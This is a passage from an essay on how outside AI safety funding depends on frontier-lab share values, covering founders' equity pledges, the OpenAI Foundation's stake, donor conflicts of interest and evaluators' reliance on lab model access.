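Safety research outside the labs may soon have far more money, much of which would come from the labs' shares. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). For every 1% of the company they own, the pledge was worth $12 billion at the share sale price and almost $18 billion in early December.

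The founders have promised to give this money away, but not specifically to AI safety. Even one-tenth of $12 billion would be $1.2 billion, which is large compared with the estimated $1.7 billion a year that Anthropic spends on safety compute. Anthropic also took a charge of about $2 billion in the third quarter for matching employees' donations, more than four times the estimate for its safety compute in the same three months. Some of those donations presumably go to AI safety groups, but there is no public breakdown.

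OpenAI's nonprofit parent is in a similar position. EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, a wiki for donors, puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26% of the company, or about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, the same stake would be worth $325 billion, though later share sales have probably reduced the percentage. If the foundation gave 1% of the $325 billion to safety each year, that would be $3.25 billion, more than any lab is known to spend on safety.

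But the foundation can't pay researchers with shares in a private company. It has to find a buyer, and OpenAI itself was struggling to raise $20 billion at that price. The foundation would have the most trouble selling just when OpenAI was short of money and might be cutting its own safety work.

A market fall would therefore reduce outside funding for safety more than the labs' own. If a lab's value halves, its optimal spending in the simple model falls by about a quarter, from $2.7 billion to $2.0 billion, while a donor whose wealth is all in that lab's shares has half as much to give. Donors could reduce this risk by selling early and holding other assets. Anthropic's founders can give away their shares and still keep control, with 50.1% of the vote.

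Dependence on share prices can also affect what donors support. A charity that owns shares in a lab loses money if regulators slow that lab down, so it might hesitate to pay for research that could lead to stricter rules. Selling the shares would remove this conflict too.

Outside evaluators also depend on the labs for access to models. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that labs give it free access to their models. METR uses this access for its own research as well as for testing. If a lab short of computing power withdrew it, METR would have to buy the same access at market prices or do less work.

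Public institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are less exposed because taxes pay for them. Their budgets don't fall automatically when Nvidia's shares do, although a crash that caused a recession would put pressure on all public spending. They can test models and publish research whatever happens to a particular lab. They lack computing power on the scale of a frontier lab, but Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP would buy it many times over.
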